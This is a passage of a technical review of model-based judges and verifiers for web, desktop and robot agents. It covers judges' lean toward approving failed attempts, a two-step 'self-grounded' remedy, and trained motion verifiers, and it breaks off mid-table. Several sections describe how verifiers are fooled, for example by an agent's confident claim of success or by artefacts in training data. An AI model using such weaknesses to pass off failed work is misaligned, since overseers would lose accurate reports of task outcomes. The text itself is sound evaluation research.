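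A low true negative rate doesn't prove that a judge leans towards approval, because a judge that can't tell failures from successes also misses failures. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two faults. It assumes that each attempt looks more or less good to the judge, with some noise, and that the judge approves whatever clears its bar. If z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, then

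discrimination = z(true positive rate) + z(true negative rate),

lean = [z(true positive rate) − z(true negative rate)] / 2.

A judge that guesses has a discrimination of 0. A judge that makes both kinds of error equally often has a lean of 0. A positive lean means the judge approves too readily.

By this calculation, GPT-5 is only moderately better than GPT-4.1 Mini at telling good attempts from bad ones. The two models differ much more in their thresholds for approval. The figures are rough because the calculation assumes a normal curve and pools two quite different benchmarks, but the difference in thresholds is too large to come from rounding.

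The bias also depends on which agent made the attempt. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of the failures of two weaker agents but only 47% of those of an agent built on the same model. Andrade and colleagues attribute such differences to the difficulty of judging capable agents, whose failed attempts contain more sensible steps. A judge that works well with a clumsy robot may therefore approve a larger share of the robot's mistakes once its policy improves.

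### Reasoning, votes and rating scales

Asking a model to reason before it answers, or to answer several times, often improves its accuracy. Andrade and colleagues tried both on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with these results in per cent:

| Method | Web, true positive | Web, true negative | Desktop, true positive | Desktop, true negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 91 | 44 | 97 | 60 |
| Written reasoning, then verdict | 90 | 47 | 97 | 63 |
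| The same, but only "success" or "failure" allowed | 90 | 36 | 99 | 61 |
| Written reasoning, most common of eight verdicts | 92 | 48 | 97 | 62 |
| Built-in reasoning mode | 90 | 55 | 95 | 73 |
| Built-in reasoning, most common of eight verdicts | 91 | 55 | 95 | 71 |

Step-by-step reasoning in the prompt raised the true negative rate by only three points. The model's built-in reasoning mode, which comes from training, added another eight to ten, but the judge still approved 45% of failed web attempts. This is partly because the judge often uses its written reasoning to defend the attempt. For example, one agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It put the first search result in the cart and stopped. The judge wrote that the agent had added the cheapest one and completed every necessary step, although the agent had never compared prices or checked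 out.

Voting did almost nothing because it only makes the model's most likely answer more likely to win, which makes the result worse when that answer is wrong. Gemini rejected failed web attempts 48% of the time on average. If a judge had a 48% chance of rejecting a given failed attempt on each vote, and the votes were independent, a majority of nine would reject it about 45% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 34% of the time.

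The chance of rejection also varies widely between attempts. With the reasoning mode on, Gemini's chance of rejecting a failed web attempt averaged 55%, yet voting still didn't help. This would be expected if the model reliably catches some failures and reliably misses others, because a vote would then give the same verdict as a single answer. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of models that judge text, found a correlation of about 0.95 between repeated votes from small Qwen models. At that level, nine votes provide about as much information as one.

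Having different models vote doesn't correct a lean towards approval if they all share it. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge written feedback on students' programs. Most approved over 96% of the valid feedback and caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the group caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid items. This veto works better than a majority vote because it takes fewer objections to reject an item, though Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best number.

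Andrade and colleagues got a larger effect by changing the cut-off for a single model. Gemini judged each web attempt eight times, and they used 605 labelled attempts to choose what share of the verdicts had to be approvals for an attempt to pass. The true negative rate rose from 41% to 68%, while the true positive rate fell from 92% to 77%. The minority of doubtful verdicts therefore contains useful information that a majority vote discards. But a developer needs several hundred labelled attempts to set the cut-off, and a cut-off of one half gave a true negative rate of only 57%.

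Adding a third option, "partial success", to the rating scale raised the true negative rate from 36% to 47% on web tasks and from 61% to 63% on desktop tasks, since the judge could give doubtful attempts the middle rating. Scales with more than three levels brought no further improvement. The models hardly ever chose "uncertain" when the scale offered it.

Numerical scores also leaned towards approval. On a scale from 1 to 10, Gemini gave about 74% of web attempts a score in the top tenth of the range. A judge that gives most candidates nearly the same high score can't rank them well for best-of-N selection. Gemini scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 65% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

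### Writing the standard first

Andrade and colleagues' remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgment into two calls to the same model. In the first, the model receives the task and the opening screenshot and describes how such a task should go. It sees none of the agent's actions. In the second, it receives the whole attempt together with its own description, and judges the one against the other:

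k ~ P(standard | task, opening image),

verdict ~ P(verdict | task, whole attempt, k).

For the deodorant task, the first call produced a list that included sorting the results by price and checking out. The second call did not judge the attempt a success, because the agent had not compared prices.

Asking the model to describe good behaviour and then judge the attempt in the same answer raised the true negative rate on web tasks only from 47% to 49%. Splitting the same instructions into two calls raised it to 67%, and a prompt written for the first call raised it to 71%. Andrade and colleagues found that a model that has already seen the attempt tends to write a standard the attempt meets. Giving the judge a web search tool instead did not help, and the true negative rate was 44%.

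The method improved every model they tested. The arrows show the change from the plain verifier to the two-step one.

| Verifier | True positive rate | True negative rate | Discrimination | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96 → 92 | 40 → 65 | 1.50 → 1.79 | 1.00 → 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 → 88 | 55 → 76 | 1.68 → 1.88 | 0.71 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | 86 → 85 | 78 → 87 | 1.85 → 2.16 | 0.15 → −0.04 |

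In 100 attempts with the mix of successes and failures in these benchmarks, the two-step Gemini judge would catch about 13 more of the 60 failures but also wrongly reject two or three more of the 40 successes. The higher discrimination figures suggest that the method makes the judge better at telling successes from failures, not just stricter.

Some of the wrongly rejected successes are debatable. If an agent buys the first search result without checking that it is the cheapest, and it happens to be, a script may pass the attempt while the two-step judge rejects it. Others are plain mistakes. In one task, a correct answer could come from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required a comparison of the two, and the agent ran out of steps. Wrong rejections rarely led to failure when the judge supervised a web agent as it worked. The judge wrongly rejected a successful attempt on 7.4%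 of tasks, and the agent went on to fail on only 0.8% of tasks.

The idea would be easy to apply before execution. A judge could first write that a robot must locate a tennis racket before picking it up, and only then see the proposal to pick it up. Andrade and colleagues did not test the idea on proposed household actions, and the model's general knowledge might not include a simulator's peculiar rules.

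### Fifty attempts to hang a tool

The robot test uses the hardest task in robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The arm has to insert an L-shaped hook into a base and then hang a wrench on it. Its policy issues low-level actions in short sequences. Gemini 2.5 Flash checks images of the scene every 20 time steps, up to a limit of 700. If it judges the attempt to be off track, the policy generates a new sequence. Gemini therefore judges the attempt from the effects of actions already taken and never assesses a proposed motion.

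In the two-step version, the model first predicts from the opening image how the scene should look at the current time step, then compares the prediction with the actual scene. Andrade and colleagues ran 50 attempts under each condition:

| Result | No verifier | Plain verifier | Two-step verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part done | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| Hook inserted, tool not hung | 22 | 31 | 20 |
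| Both parts done | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| Completion rate | 24% | 16% | 32% |

Andrade and colleagues conclude that the plain verifier helped the robot complete the first part but approved too readily to help it complete the second. The results fit this explanation, but the numbers are small. The gain from 24% to 32% is four attempts, with a standard error of about nine percentage points. Even the difference between the two verifiers, 8 completions against 16, could be due to chance.

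The robot replanned 88 times without a verifier, 89 times with the plain one and 96 times with the two-step one, apparently as averages per attempt. A plain verifier that steps in about once per attempt is permissive. Chance better explains the one-third drop in the robot's completions, since so few interventions are unlikely to have caused it.

It is also unclear whether the two-step verifier helped because its judgments were accurate. In an example from the paper, it declared a failure at time step 0 because the robot had not yet inserted the hook or hung the tool. A new action sequence might free a stuck arm even if the verdict that prompted it was wrong. The paper does not compare the verifier with replanning equally often at random moments, which would settle this. The experiment shows that the method can run on a robot, but it is only weak evidence that the method improves the robot's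 performance.

### Possible causes

Andrade and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training. Pretraining may leave a model with knowledge that it can't retrieve when a question is asked in the wrong form, and training on human feedback may teach it to please people instead of telling the truth. The two-step results partly support the first idea, because the model's own knowledge was enough to correct many of its verdicts. But the study did not compare models before and after either kind of training.

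Other work is evidence against a general tendency to agree. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five text models, including GPT-4o, leaned towards "no" when answering yes-or-no questions. Models that take images often do lean towards "yes", but training on preferences can reverse this. In *VaPR* (2025), models trained on example answers said "yes" too often, but after further training on preferences between answers, they said "no" more often than "yes". Preference training therefore does not in itself cause the lean towards "yes", although training that rewards pleasing answers still could.

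In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) found a cause of excessive "yes" answers in one small model, LLaVA-1.5. Its later layers direct much of their attention to the fixed text that precedes every image. When Chan and colleagues shifted that attention to the image and the question, the model said "yes" less often on all six of their main benchmarks and became more accurate on five. Shifting it to the question helped more than shifting it to the image, so too little attention to the image was not the only problem. The experiment is causal, which is rare in this literature, but it tested short answers from an old model. It can't fully explain agreement bias, because Andrade and colleagues also found the bias with numerical scales that offer no "yes".

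Judges may also mistake activity for success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that models judging text-based agents treated long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of a finished task, even when no action had changed anything. Models might make the same error when judging a robot that moves around a kitchen a lot without completing its task.

Poor perception is the explanation most directly relevant to robots. In *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) had general models assess people exercising, diving and skating. The models tended to call the movements correct regardless of the footage. To remove the effect of this lean, the researchers showed two performances and asked which was better, so the models no longer had to decide whether a movement was good enough to count as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose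 correctly 80% of the time with still images of exercises, but only 51% and 52% of the time with two sets of gym videos, where guessing would score 50%. Correcting the lean would therefore not have made it a useful judge of those videos.

The models' reasoning suggests how poor perception can turn into approval. One wrote, "The person is in a squat, so the trunk is likely parallel." It filled in what it couldn't see with what usually happens in a squat. Self-grounded verification also has the model recall what usually happens, but that method reduces approval, probably because the record it checks is clearer. In a list of web actions, a missing price comparison is easy to spot if the model expects one. When a camera can't show whether a gripper has closed on a cup, a model that expects it to close may assume that it has. Andrade and colleagues report that many of the errors that remained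 after the two-step method came from perception, such as miscounting the objects in a picture.

### How much stronger models help

Newer models lean less, and the best of them hardly lean at all on ordinary cases. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 models on 1,019 attempts by computer-using agents, again after execution and with no robots. People labelled every attempt. A subset of 284 hard cases consists mostly of attempts on which the annotators had disagreed, including many failures that look like finished tasks. These are the true positive and true negative rates for five of the models, in per cent:

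| Verifier | All attempts | Hard attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8 and 46.3 | 98.8 and 1.5 |
| GPT-4o | 96.8 and 69.0 | 90.7 and 17.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 and 79.8 | 86.0 and 44.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 and 87.2 | 47.7 and 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 and 88.9 | 69.8 and 69.7 |

Sun and colleagues say that every family of models is biased towards leniency. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all judges and about two to one among the strongest. Part of that imbalance comes from the test set, in which 57% of the attempts were failures. The error rates are more mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 is too strict, as are some detectors trained for robots, which reject nearly everything. Gemini 3 Flash, the top model in FailBench, is clearly lenient, and more so on hard cases.

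These judges relied on the agent's account of its own work. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, while altering the screenshots changed 5% to 7%. A failed attempt that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore especially likely to pass. A robot's verifier would face the same risk if it received the policy's reasoning along with the proposed action, as the one in VeGAS does. Withholding that reasoning is an easy but incomplete precaution, since the judges that Andrade and colleagues tested never saw the agent's reasoning and still approved too much.

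Extra reasoning helped the weaker judges by a few points but barely helped the strongest. A vote among the top three models beat the best single model by only about a point, although on 99% of the attempts at least one judge in the whole pool was right.

On the hard attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly rejected successes as often as it wrongly approved failures. It leaned towards neither approval nor rejection, yet it was still wrong about three times in ten. Prompting it to be stricter would only replace some wrong approvals with wrong rejections, so a better judge of such cases would have to extract more information from the evidence.

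## How verifiers of robot motions are trained

General models can work out very little from the numbers in a motion command, so training has to teach a verifier how those numbers relate to the scene. Recorded demonstrations help because they pair images and instructions with motions that worked, but they contain few or no bad motions. Singhi and colleagues made up for the same lack of bad examples in household steps by having a language model invent mistakes. That method is unlikely to work for motion commands if language models can't interpret them.

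Developers instead compute the wrong examples. They either sample or distort motions and measure how far each one is from the demonstrated motion, or they pair a correct motion with the wrong scene. The resulting verifiers judge a motion before the robot executes it and leave the policy unchanged.

### Ranking motions by their distance from a demonstration

In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) built their training data from Bridge V2, a collection of more than 40,000 recordings of one type of robot arm. At a given moment in a recording, they had OpenVLA, an open robot policy, propose many motions. They grouped similar proposals, kept one from each group and formed every possible pair. In each pair, the motion closer to the demonstrated one counts as better, as measured by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the numbers describing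 the two motions. The method needs no human labels and produced 20 million comparisons.

Here is an invented example, in centimetres, that leaves out rotation and the gripper:

| Motion | Forward | Left | Down | RMSE from demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sample A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sample B | 4 | −2 | 1 | 2 |

Sample A differs from the demonstration by 1 cm in each direction and sample B by 2 cm, so A wins. The verifier learns from such pairs by minimising

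loss = −log σ( R(a_W) − R(a_L) − α(Δ* − Δ̂)² ).

R is the verifier's score for a motion, given the image and the instruction. The better motion is a_W and the worse one is a_L. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Δ* is the difference between the two motions' RMSEs, and Δ̂ is the size of the difference between their scores. The weight of the last term, α, is set to 0.1. Without that term, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from comparisons, in which σ(R(a_W) − R(a_L)) is the predicted probability that the better motion wins. The last term trains the verifier to give very different scores to very different motions.

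If the verifier scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.3, the loss is 0.48, and swapping the scores raises it to 0.99. Training adjusts the verifier to lower the loss over millions of pairs. On pairs of clearly different motions, the extra term raised the F1 score from 0.83 to 0.85, but giving the term a weight of 1.0 lowered the score to 0.81. Kwok and colleagues also trained a version to predict each motion's RMSE directly, but in unfamiliar scenes the version trained on comparisons chose motions with 6% less error.

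These labels measure how closely a sample resembles one operator's choice, not whether it would succeed. Sample B might lead to an equally good grip on the other side of a mug and still lose. RMSE also treats an extra centimetre downwards like an extra centimetre sideways, though only the first might drive the gripper into the table. When both samples would fail, one is still labelled better. The labels are most reliable when there is only one good way to continue.

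The verifier began as LLaVA-7B, an open multimodal model with 7 billion parameters. Kwok and colleagues divided the range of each number in a motion into 256 steps, assigned each step a symbol in the model's vocabulary, and replaced the model's text output with a single score. They kept the general model's knowledge of images and language and trained it to interpret motions. *E-TTS* (2026) later used much the same method for its own verifier.

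### What more candidates can achieve

When the robot is running, RoboMonkey samples a few motions from the policy, five in the real-robot tests. A majority vote among them determines whether the gripper should be open or closed. The system fits a normal distribution to the other six numbers, draws 16 candidates from it and executes the one with the highest score. Drawing from the distribution takes very little computation, so a larger pool increases the verifier's running time without increasing the policy's. With 16 candidates, a decision takes about 0.65 seconds.

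Kwok and colleagues measured how the error of the best candidate falls as the pool grows. It approximately follows a power law:

log(e) ≈ log(a) + b·log(k), or equivalently e ≈ a·k^b,

where e is the RMSE of the best candidate, k is the number of candidates, and a and b are constants fitted to the data, with b negative. For OpenVLA, 10,000 candidates reduced the error by 59.3%. If the law held exactly from the first candidate onwards, b would be about −0.1, and each tenfold increase in candidates would cut the error by about 20%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 candidates would therefore bring the same proportional gain as going from one to ten, at a far higher cost.

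The law assumes a perfect verifier that always picks the candidate closest to the demonstrated motion. A working robot has no demonstration to compare with, so the law gives an upper limit on what verification can achieve. It also shows little about the quality of the policy, because with a perfect verifier, the best of about 100 motions drawn completely at random was closer to the demonstration than the motion to which OpenVLA gave the highest probability.

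Choosing among 64 samples, the trained verifier cut the error by 21%. By the rough calculation above, a perfect verifier would have cut it by about a third. V-GPS, an earlier verifier that estimates the value of each motion, cut the error by only 6% and got worse with more than eight candidates. A larger pool is more likely to include a bad motion that a flawed verifier overrates.

On the robot's tasks, RoboMonkey did better than the unaided policy in all three settings:

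| Setting | OpenVLA alone | With RoboMonkey |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, four simulated tasks like those in the training data | about 38% | 47.5% |
| Real arm, four tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions | 35% | 60% |
| LIBERO-Long, ten long simulated tasks, after further training of both models | 49.8% | 56.5% |

The 25-point gain on the real arm is the largest but also the least certain, because each method had only 40 trials, which gives the gain a standard error of about 11 points. The SIMPLER result is slightly inflated, since Kwok and colleagues tried several pool sizes and reported the best one for each task. On LIBERO-Long, about a third of the total gain came from one task, putting soup and sauce in a basket, and two tasks didn't improve.

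Training the verifier on more comparisons raised average success on SIMPLER from 37.5% to 46.3%, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The verifier trained on the least data did no better than the policy alone, and beating the policy took more than a million comparisons.

### Adding a direction to the score

RoboMonkey cannot correct the motions it has drawn, so if they all stop short of a cup, it executes one that stops short. In *RoVer*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that also outputs a direction in which to change the motion. The verifier has about 200 million parameters, of which training adjusts only 40 million. Its inputs are images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the robot's position, the instruction and one candidate motion. It returns a score and six numbers that describe how to change the arm's movement and rotation.

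To make a training example, Dai and colleagues add random noise to a demonstrated motion. The result, which they call the anchor, stands in for a slightly wrong proposal from a policy. The correct direction points from the anchor back to the demonstration:

u = (a_e − a_anc) / ‖a_e − a_anc‖,

where a_e is the demonstrated motion, a_anc is the anchor and the denominator is the distance between them. If sample A in the table above were the anchor, u would be about (0.58, −0.58, −0.58), meaning further forward, further right and less far down. They then draw two more motions near the anchor, one on the side facing the demonstration and one on the opposite side. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

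direction loss = 1 − û·u,

score loss = −log σ( r(a_i) − r(a_j) ).

Here û is the predicted direction, scaled to length 1. The direction loss is 0 for a perfect prediction, 1 for one at right angles to the correct direction and 2 for the opposite direction. In the score loss, r is the verifier's score and a_i is the motion closer to the demonstration. The score loss is the same as RoboMonkey's without the extra term, and it has the same weakness. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that closeness to an expert's motion is only a stand-in for quality.

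In early experiments, Dai and colleagues trained the verifier to compare only noisy copies of the demonstrated motion, without an anchor, and it performed poorly. A working robot's candidates cluster around the policy's guess instead of the right answer, so the training pairs were unlike the motions the verifier would have to score. The verifier also tended to give every motion nearly the same score. Dai and colleagues suspected that the image and text features were masking small differences between motions, and they fixed the problem by adding a small network that amplifies the motion signal. A general model that receives a large image and only a few digits describing the motion may have a similar problem, though these experiments didn't test one.

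At inference time, the policy proposes several motions. RoVer creates variations of each one within a limited angle of the predicted direction, scores them all and executes the one with the best score. It processes the images once and reuses the result for every candidate, which reduces the time for 100 candidates from 4.1 seconds to 0.6.

Dai and colleagues tested the same verifier with three policies on CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot receives five instructions in a row. They trained the verifier in three of the simulator's environments and tested it in a fourth.

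| Policy | Instructions completed, alone | With RoVer | All five completed, alone | With RoVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | 3.19 | 3.33 | 43.4% | 48.7% |
| Dita | 3.61 | 3.84 | 50.0% | 59.2% |
| MoDE | 4.01 | 4.12 | 63.5% | 66.6% |

The researchers measured a baseline without RoVer only for GR-1. They took the baselines for Dita and MoDE from a public leaderboard. GR-1 scored 3.19 on their own equipment and 3.06 on the leaderboard, a difference about as large as RoVer's gains for GR-1 and MoDE. Part of the improvement for Dita and MoDE could therefore come from the test set-up. The RoVer figures are also the best across the numbers of candidates tested.

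With the same number of candidates, variations along the predicted direction beat random variations for two of the policies, GR-1 and Dita. The results for MoDE were inconsistent. Dai and colleagues attribute this to MoDE planning several motions at once, while RoVer scores only the first motion in each plan.

On a real robot, RoVer raised the number of successful trials from 51 to 62 out of 70. Most of the gain came from trials with objects in new positions, where successes rose from 14 to 22 out of 30. A small correction to a nearly right motion probably matters most in these trials.

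### Matching motions to instructions

A smooth, accurate motion can still be wrong if the robot has misunderstood the instruction. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a verifier called CoVer. Given a large batch of recorded examples, CoVer learns to match each motion with its own image and instruction, and the other motions in the batch serve as the wrong answers. This training signal differs from that of RoboMonkey, which Jacky Kwok also led, in that CoVer never measures the distance between two motions.

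One part of the network turns the image and instruction of example i into a list of numbers, f_i. Another part turns the motion of example j, together with the robot's recent motions, into a list of the same length, a_j. Both are scaled to length 1. Their match is the product s_ij = f_i·a_j, which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. For a batch of B examples,

loss = −(1/2B) Σ_i [ log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ij) ) + log( exp(s_ii) / Σ_j exp(s_ji) ) ].

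The first term is small when scene i matches its own motion better than any other motion in the batch, and the second is small when motion i matches its own scene better than any other scene. This method is called contrastive learning. The final verifier has a billion parameters and was trained on 20 million samples in batches of 32,768, so each correct match is compared with 32,767 alternatives.

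The samples come from Bridge V2, the same recordings RoboMonkey used, but with 16 times as many instructions. The added instructions reword the originals, which teaches the verifier that "put the zucchini on the towel" and "set the green squash on the cloth" call for the same motion.

Contrastive learning doesn't require creating failures, but it has other sources of error. Reaching down and closing the gripper may be right in many scenes, so some of the motions treated as wrong in a batch would have worked. Most of the others come from different situations and are easier to reject than a near miss. Even so, CoVer was only moderately accurate at telling the right motion from a random one. It accepted 78% of the right motions, and 76.5% of the motions it accepted were right. If the test contained equal numbers of right and random motions, its balanced accuracy was about 0.77.

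CoVer also uses rewording when the robot is in operation. Before the robot starts, GPT-4o looks at the scene and writes eight versions of the instruction, which takes about 11 seconds. At each decision, the policy proposes five short sequences of motions for each version, giving 40 candidates. The verifier scores every candidate against the user's original instruction, so a bad rewording can't change the standard. If s_kj is the score of candidate j for version k, and M is the number of candidates per version, the system first finds the version with the highest average,

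S_k = (1/M) Σ_j s_kj,

and then executes the highest-scoring candidate for that version.

In one test, the instruction was "Strategically position the energy can on the wide platter." The scene contained a blue Red Bull can and a red cola can, and policies often choose the cola because of the word "red". GPT-4o's rewordings of the instruction included "Place the blue can on the yellow plate", which a policy can follow more easily.

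### Training a verifier or training the policy further

The reworded instructions could also serve as extra training data for the policy. Kwok and colleagues compared these two uses of the data with π0, a widely used robot policy. All methods received awkwardly worded instructions like the one about the energy can. These are the average success rates on SIMPLER, in per cent:

| Method | Four familiar tasks | Three tasks with unfamiliar objects |
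|---|---|---|
| π0 | 41.5 | 29.7 |
| π0 with one random rewording | 42.3 | 28.7 |
| π0 trained further on reworded instructions | 44.0 | 48.7 |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0 | 61.0 |
| π0 trained further, with CoVer | 65.5 | 62.0 |

Training the verifier improved results more than further training the policy did, by 13 points on familiar tasks and 12 on unfamiliar ones, and took about a quarter of the computation. The abstract gives larger advantages of 22 and 13 points, but these match the last row of the table, where the policy also had the additional training. The third and fourth rows are the fairer comparison.

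This is good evidence that a verifier can be a better use of the same data, but the two systems did not run with equal resources. The version with CoVer could choose among 40 candidates and had GPT-4o's help with the wording. That help was not enough without a verifier to choose among the results, since a random rewording cut success at stacking blocks from 17% to 1%. CoVer beat the retrained policy by 27 points on stacking blocks but only matched it on putting a carrot on a plate.

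CoVer raised the average success rate of π0.5, a newer policy, from 3.8% to 13.1% on the PolaRiS benchmark. Most of the gain came from one of the three tasks, scrubbing a pan, where success rose from 10.7% to 33.3%. A verifier could do little to help on the other two because the policy almost never completed them.

CoVer got better at picking the demonstrated motion out of 64 candidates with every kind of scaling that Kwok and colleagues tried. Accuracy rose as they increased the number of reworded instructions from 8 to 64 per original, the model's size from 250 million to 1 billion parameters, and the batch size from 2,048 to 8,192 examples. Averaging the outputs of up to eight separately trained verifiers also helped. Much of the benefit of a larger model apparently came from better handling of language, since the step from 250 million to 500 million parameters made the text encoder seven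 times as large but left the image encoder the same size.

Adding candidates had quickly diminishing returns. The RMSE of CoVer's chosen motion fell from 0.166 with one candidate to 0.155 with two, 0.149 with four and 0.147 with 16, so more than half of the improvement came from the second candidate.

In the same tests, π0's success on familiar tasks fell from 41.5% to 7.5% when RoboMonkey's verifier chose the motions. Kwok and colleagues suggest this happened because the verifier had learned from OpenVLA's proposals, which differ from π0's, and because it scored single motions, which broke up the coherent sequences that π0 plans. They did not test these explanations separately. The original RoboMonkey study had paired the verifier with three other policies and found 5% to 15% less error, but it measured only the distance from demonstrated motions, without running the tasks. Lower error on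 recordings is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will help a robot complete its tasks.

### Comparisons with untrained models

RoboMonkey, RoVer and CoVer compare their verifiers with the unaided policy, random choices or other trained verifiers, but never with an untrained general model. CoVer does use GPT-4o, but only to rewrite instructions. The gains therefore show that these trained verifiers help, but they don't show that an untrained general model would have failed as a judge.

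Hsieh and colleagues do make that comparison, in four simulated tasks with a choice between two candidates. They trained their verifier on the policy's own attempts, 100 per task, rather than on demonstrations or artificial mistakes, and labelled every motion with the final result of its attempt. A good motion gets a bad label if the robot later drops the object, but such errors can partly cancel out over many attempts. The verifier has fewer than a million parameters and gets its image features from the policy's image encoder.

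The policy succeeded 78.8% of the time by itself, 77.5% with a random choice between two candidates and 82.3% with the trained verifier. Neither GPT-5 nor GPT-6 Astra did better than the trained verifier, although both received the images, the recent history and the numbers for each motion. They were also far slower, with a decision typically taking 7.4 seconds with Astra and 27.7 seconds with GPT-5, compared with 0.7 seconds with the trained verifier.

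This is the most direct evidence for training a verifier of motions, but it is weak evidence about accuracy. The best verifier beat a random choice by less than five points, so the test leaves little room for judges to differ. GPT-5 had only 60 attempts, so its success rate has a standard error of about five points. Even the trained verifier's gain of 3.5 points over the policy could be due to chance. Its gain on a real robot is much more convincing. Success rose from 67 to 101 out of 150 trials, but Hsieh and colleagues did not test the general models there. The speed difference is large enough to make the trained verifier the better choice for a robot that needs a new decision every second.

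A general model can help choose motions if it doesn't have to read them as numbers. Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, used a general model without further training to draw the gripper's intended path on an image of the starting scene. A simple program then projects each candidate motion onto the image and picks the one closest to the path. The model draws the path only once, so scoring takes less than a millisecond. In four real-robot tasks with 50 trials each, this method succeeded in 56% to 60% of trials, while a version of V-GPS trained for that robot never exceeded 48%.

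The result shows that geometry can replace some of what training supplies. It doesn't show that the method beats good trained verifiers, because V-GPS was also the weakest method in RoboMonkey's real-robot tests. Another limitation is that the fixed path becomes outdated if an object moves.

Trained verifiers may also do better when they don't have to work from raw motions. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) compared two verifiers trained on the same preferences between candidates. One received the motion itself, and the other received a world model's prediction of the resulting state, an approach similar to FOREWARN's. The second did better, especially on tasks that varied the objects, but the experiment did not establish why.

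An untrained judge's score also depends on how developers extract it. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pairs of videos of finished robot attempts, where the judge had to pick the one showing more progress. Its method averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of taking the most likely score. If a model assigns 60% to a score of 15 and 40% to 16, the result is 15.4, so ties are much rarer. With this method and eight repetitions, an untrained Qwen model with 35 billion parameters chose correctly 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% when it gave ordinary whole-number scores. The best of the trained robot judges, with 8 billion parameters, reached 81.4%. Weighted scores would be easy to try on proposed household steps.

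## Whether trained judges hold up on unfamiliar data

Developers usually test a trained judge on data that resembles its training data, but people often use it with a different robot in a different room. In FailBench, all five purpose-built detectors scored lower than their base models on recordings that came mostly from other laboratories. Yet the developers of several of these detectors had published good results, some of them on data the detector was not trained on. Both findings can be true if new data can differ from the training data in several ways and a judge handles only some of those differences.

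### Four kinds of change

A trained judge may have to assess actions proposed by a policy it did not train with. VeGAS's verifier improved the choices of large policies that were new to it. RoboMonkey's verifier did poorly with a new policy, π0, which completed far fewer tasks when the verifier chose its motions.

The task or its wording may be new. The success classifier in the FOREWARN experiments failed here because it never received the instruction.

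*FailSafe* (2025) reports a judge that coped with both new objects and a new robot. The judge was trained only on the Franka Panda arm, then used to help a policy that controlled a different arm, the xArm 6. The policy's success at stacking cubes rose from 56% to 76%, with no losses on the other tasks. The paper attributes the transfer to failures looking much the same across robots. These figures measure how well the policy did with help, so they don't show how accurate the judge's verdicts were.

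Finally, the robot may fail in a new way. This is the hardest change to test, because developers create most of the failures in their datasets artificially and tend to use the same method to create them for both training and testing.

### What a detector can learn instead of failure

Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a detector can score well by recognising traces of the method used to create the failures. Guardian's training data contain a clear example. To show a robot making no progress, Pacaud and colleagues replaced the image from after the step in a successful recording with the image from before it, which made the two images identical. That would almost never happen in a real failure, because the arm has usually moved and the camera adds noise. Guardian caught 96% of no-progress failures, compared with 61% of those in which the robot left the right object in the wrong place or state.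 These figures don't prove that Guardian relied on identical images, but a much simpler program could have caught many of the same failures by checking whether the two images matched.

A detector can also learn how common failures are in its training data. If q is the share of failures, a detector trained to estimate the probability of failure learns

log odds of failure = log [ P(evidence | failure) / P(evidence | success) ] + log [ q / (1 − q) ].

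The detector may find no usable evidence in unfamiliar footage. The first term is then close to zero, so the verdict depends only on q. A detector trained on 80% failures would give every such attempt an 80% chance of having failed. This may be why RoboFAC-7B rejected nearly everything, if its training data had as large a share of failures as its developers' test set. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures removes this problem, but it doesn't remove any traces.

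### Good recordings with the wrong instruction

*I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect attempts in which the robot does something sensible that isn't what the instruction asked for. It creates examples of these failures without editing any images, by taking successful demonstrations from the CALVIN simulator and pairing half of them with the instruction for a different task of the same type. For example, a demonstration of turning a pink block to the right becomes a failure when paired with the instruction to turn it to the left. The detector judges each attempt after execution, from a few frames combined into one picture.

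Grislain and colleagues built their judge by fine-tuning PaliGemma2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and then attaching three small classifiers to different layers of the network. Each classifier's output counts as one vote toward the verdict, and the model's written answer counts as two.

In their precision and recall, the positive case is an attempt that matches its instruction, so recall is the true positive rate. The published figures for one camera imply a test set of 106 matching and 97 mismatched attempts. The last two columns are calculated from them.

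| Judge | Accuracy | Matching attempts approved | Mismatched attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
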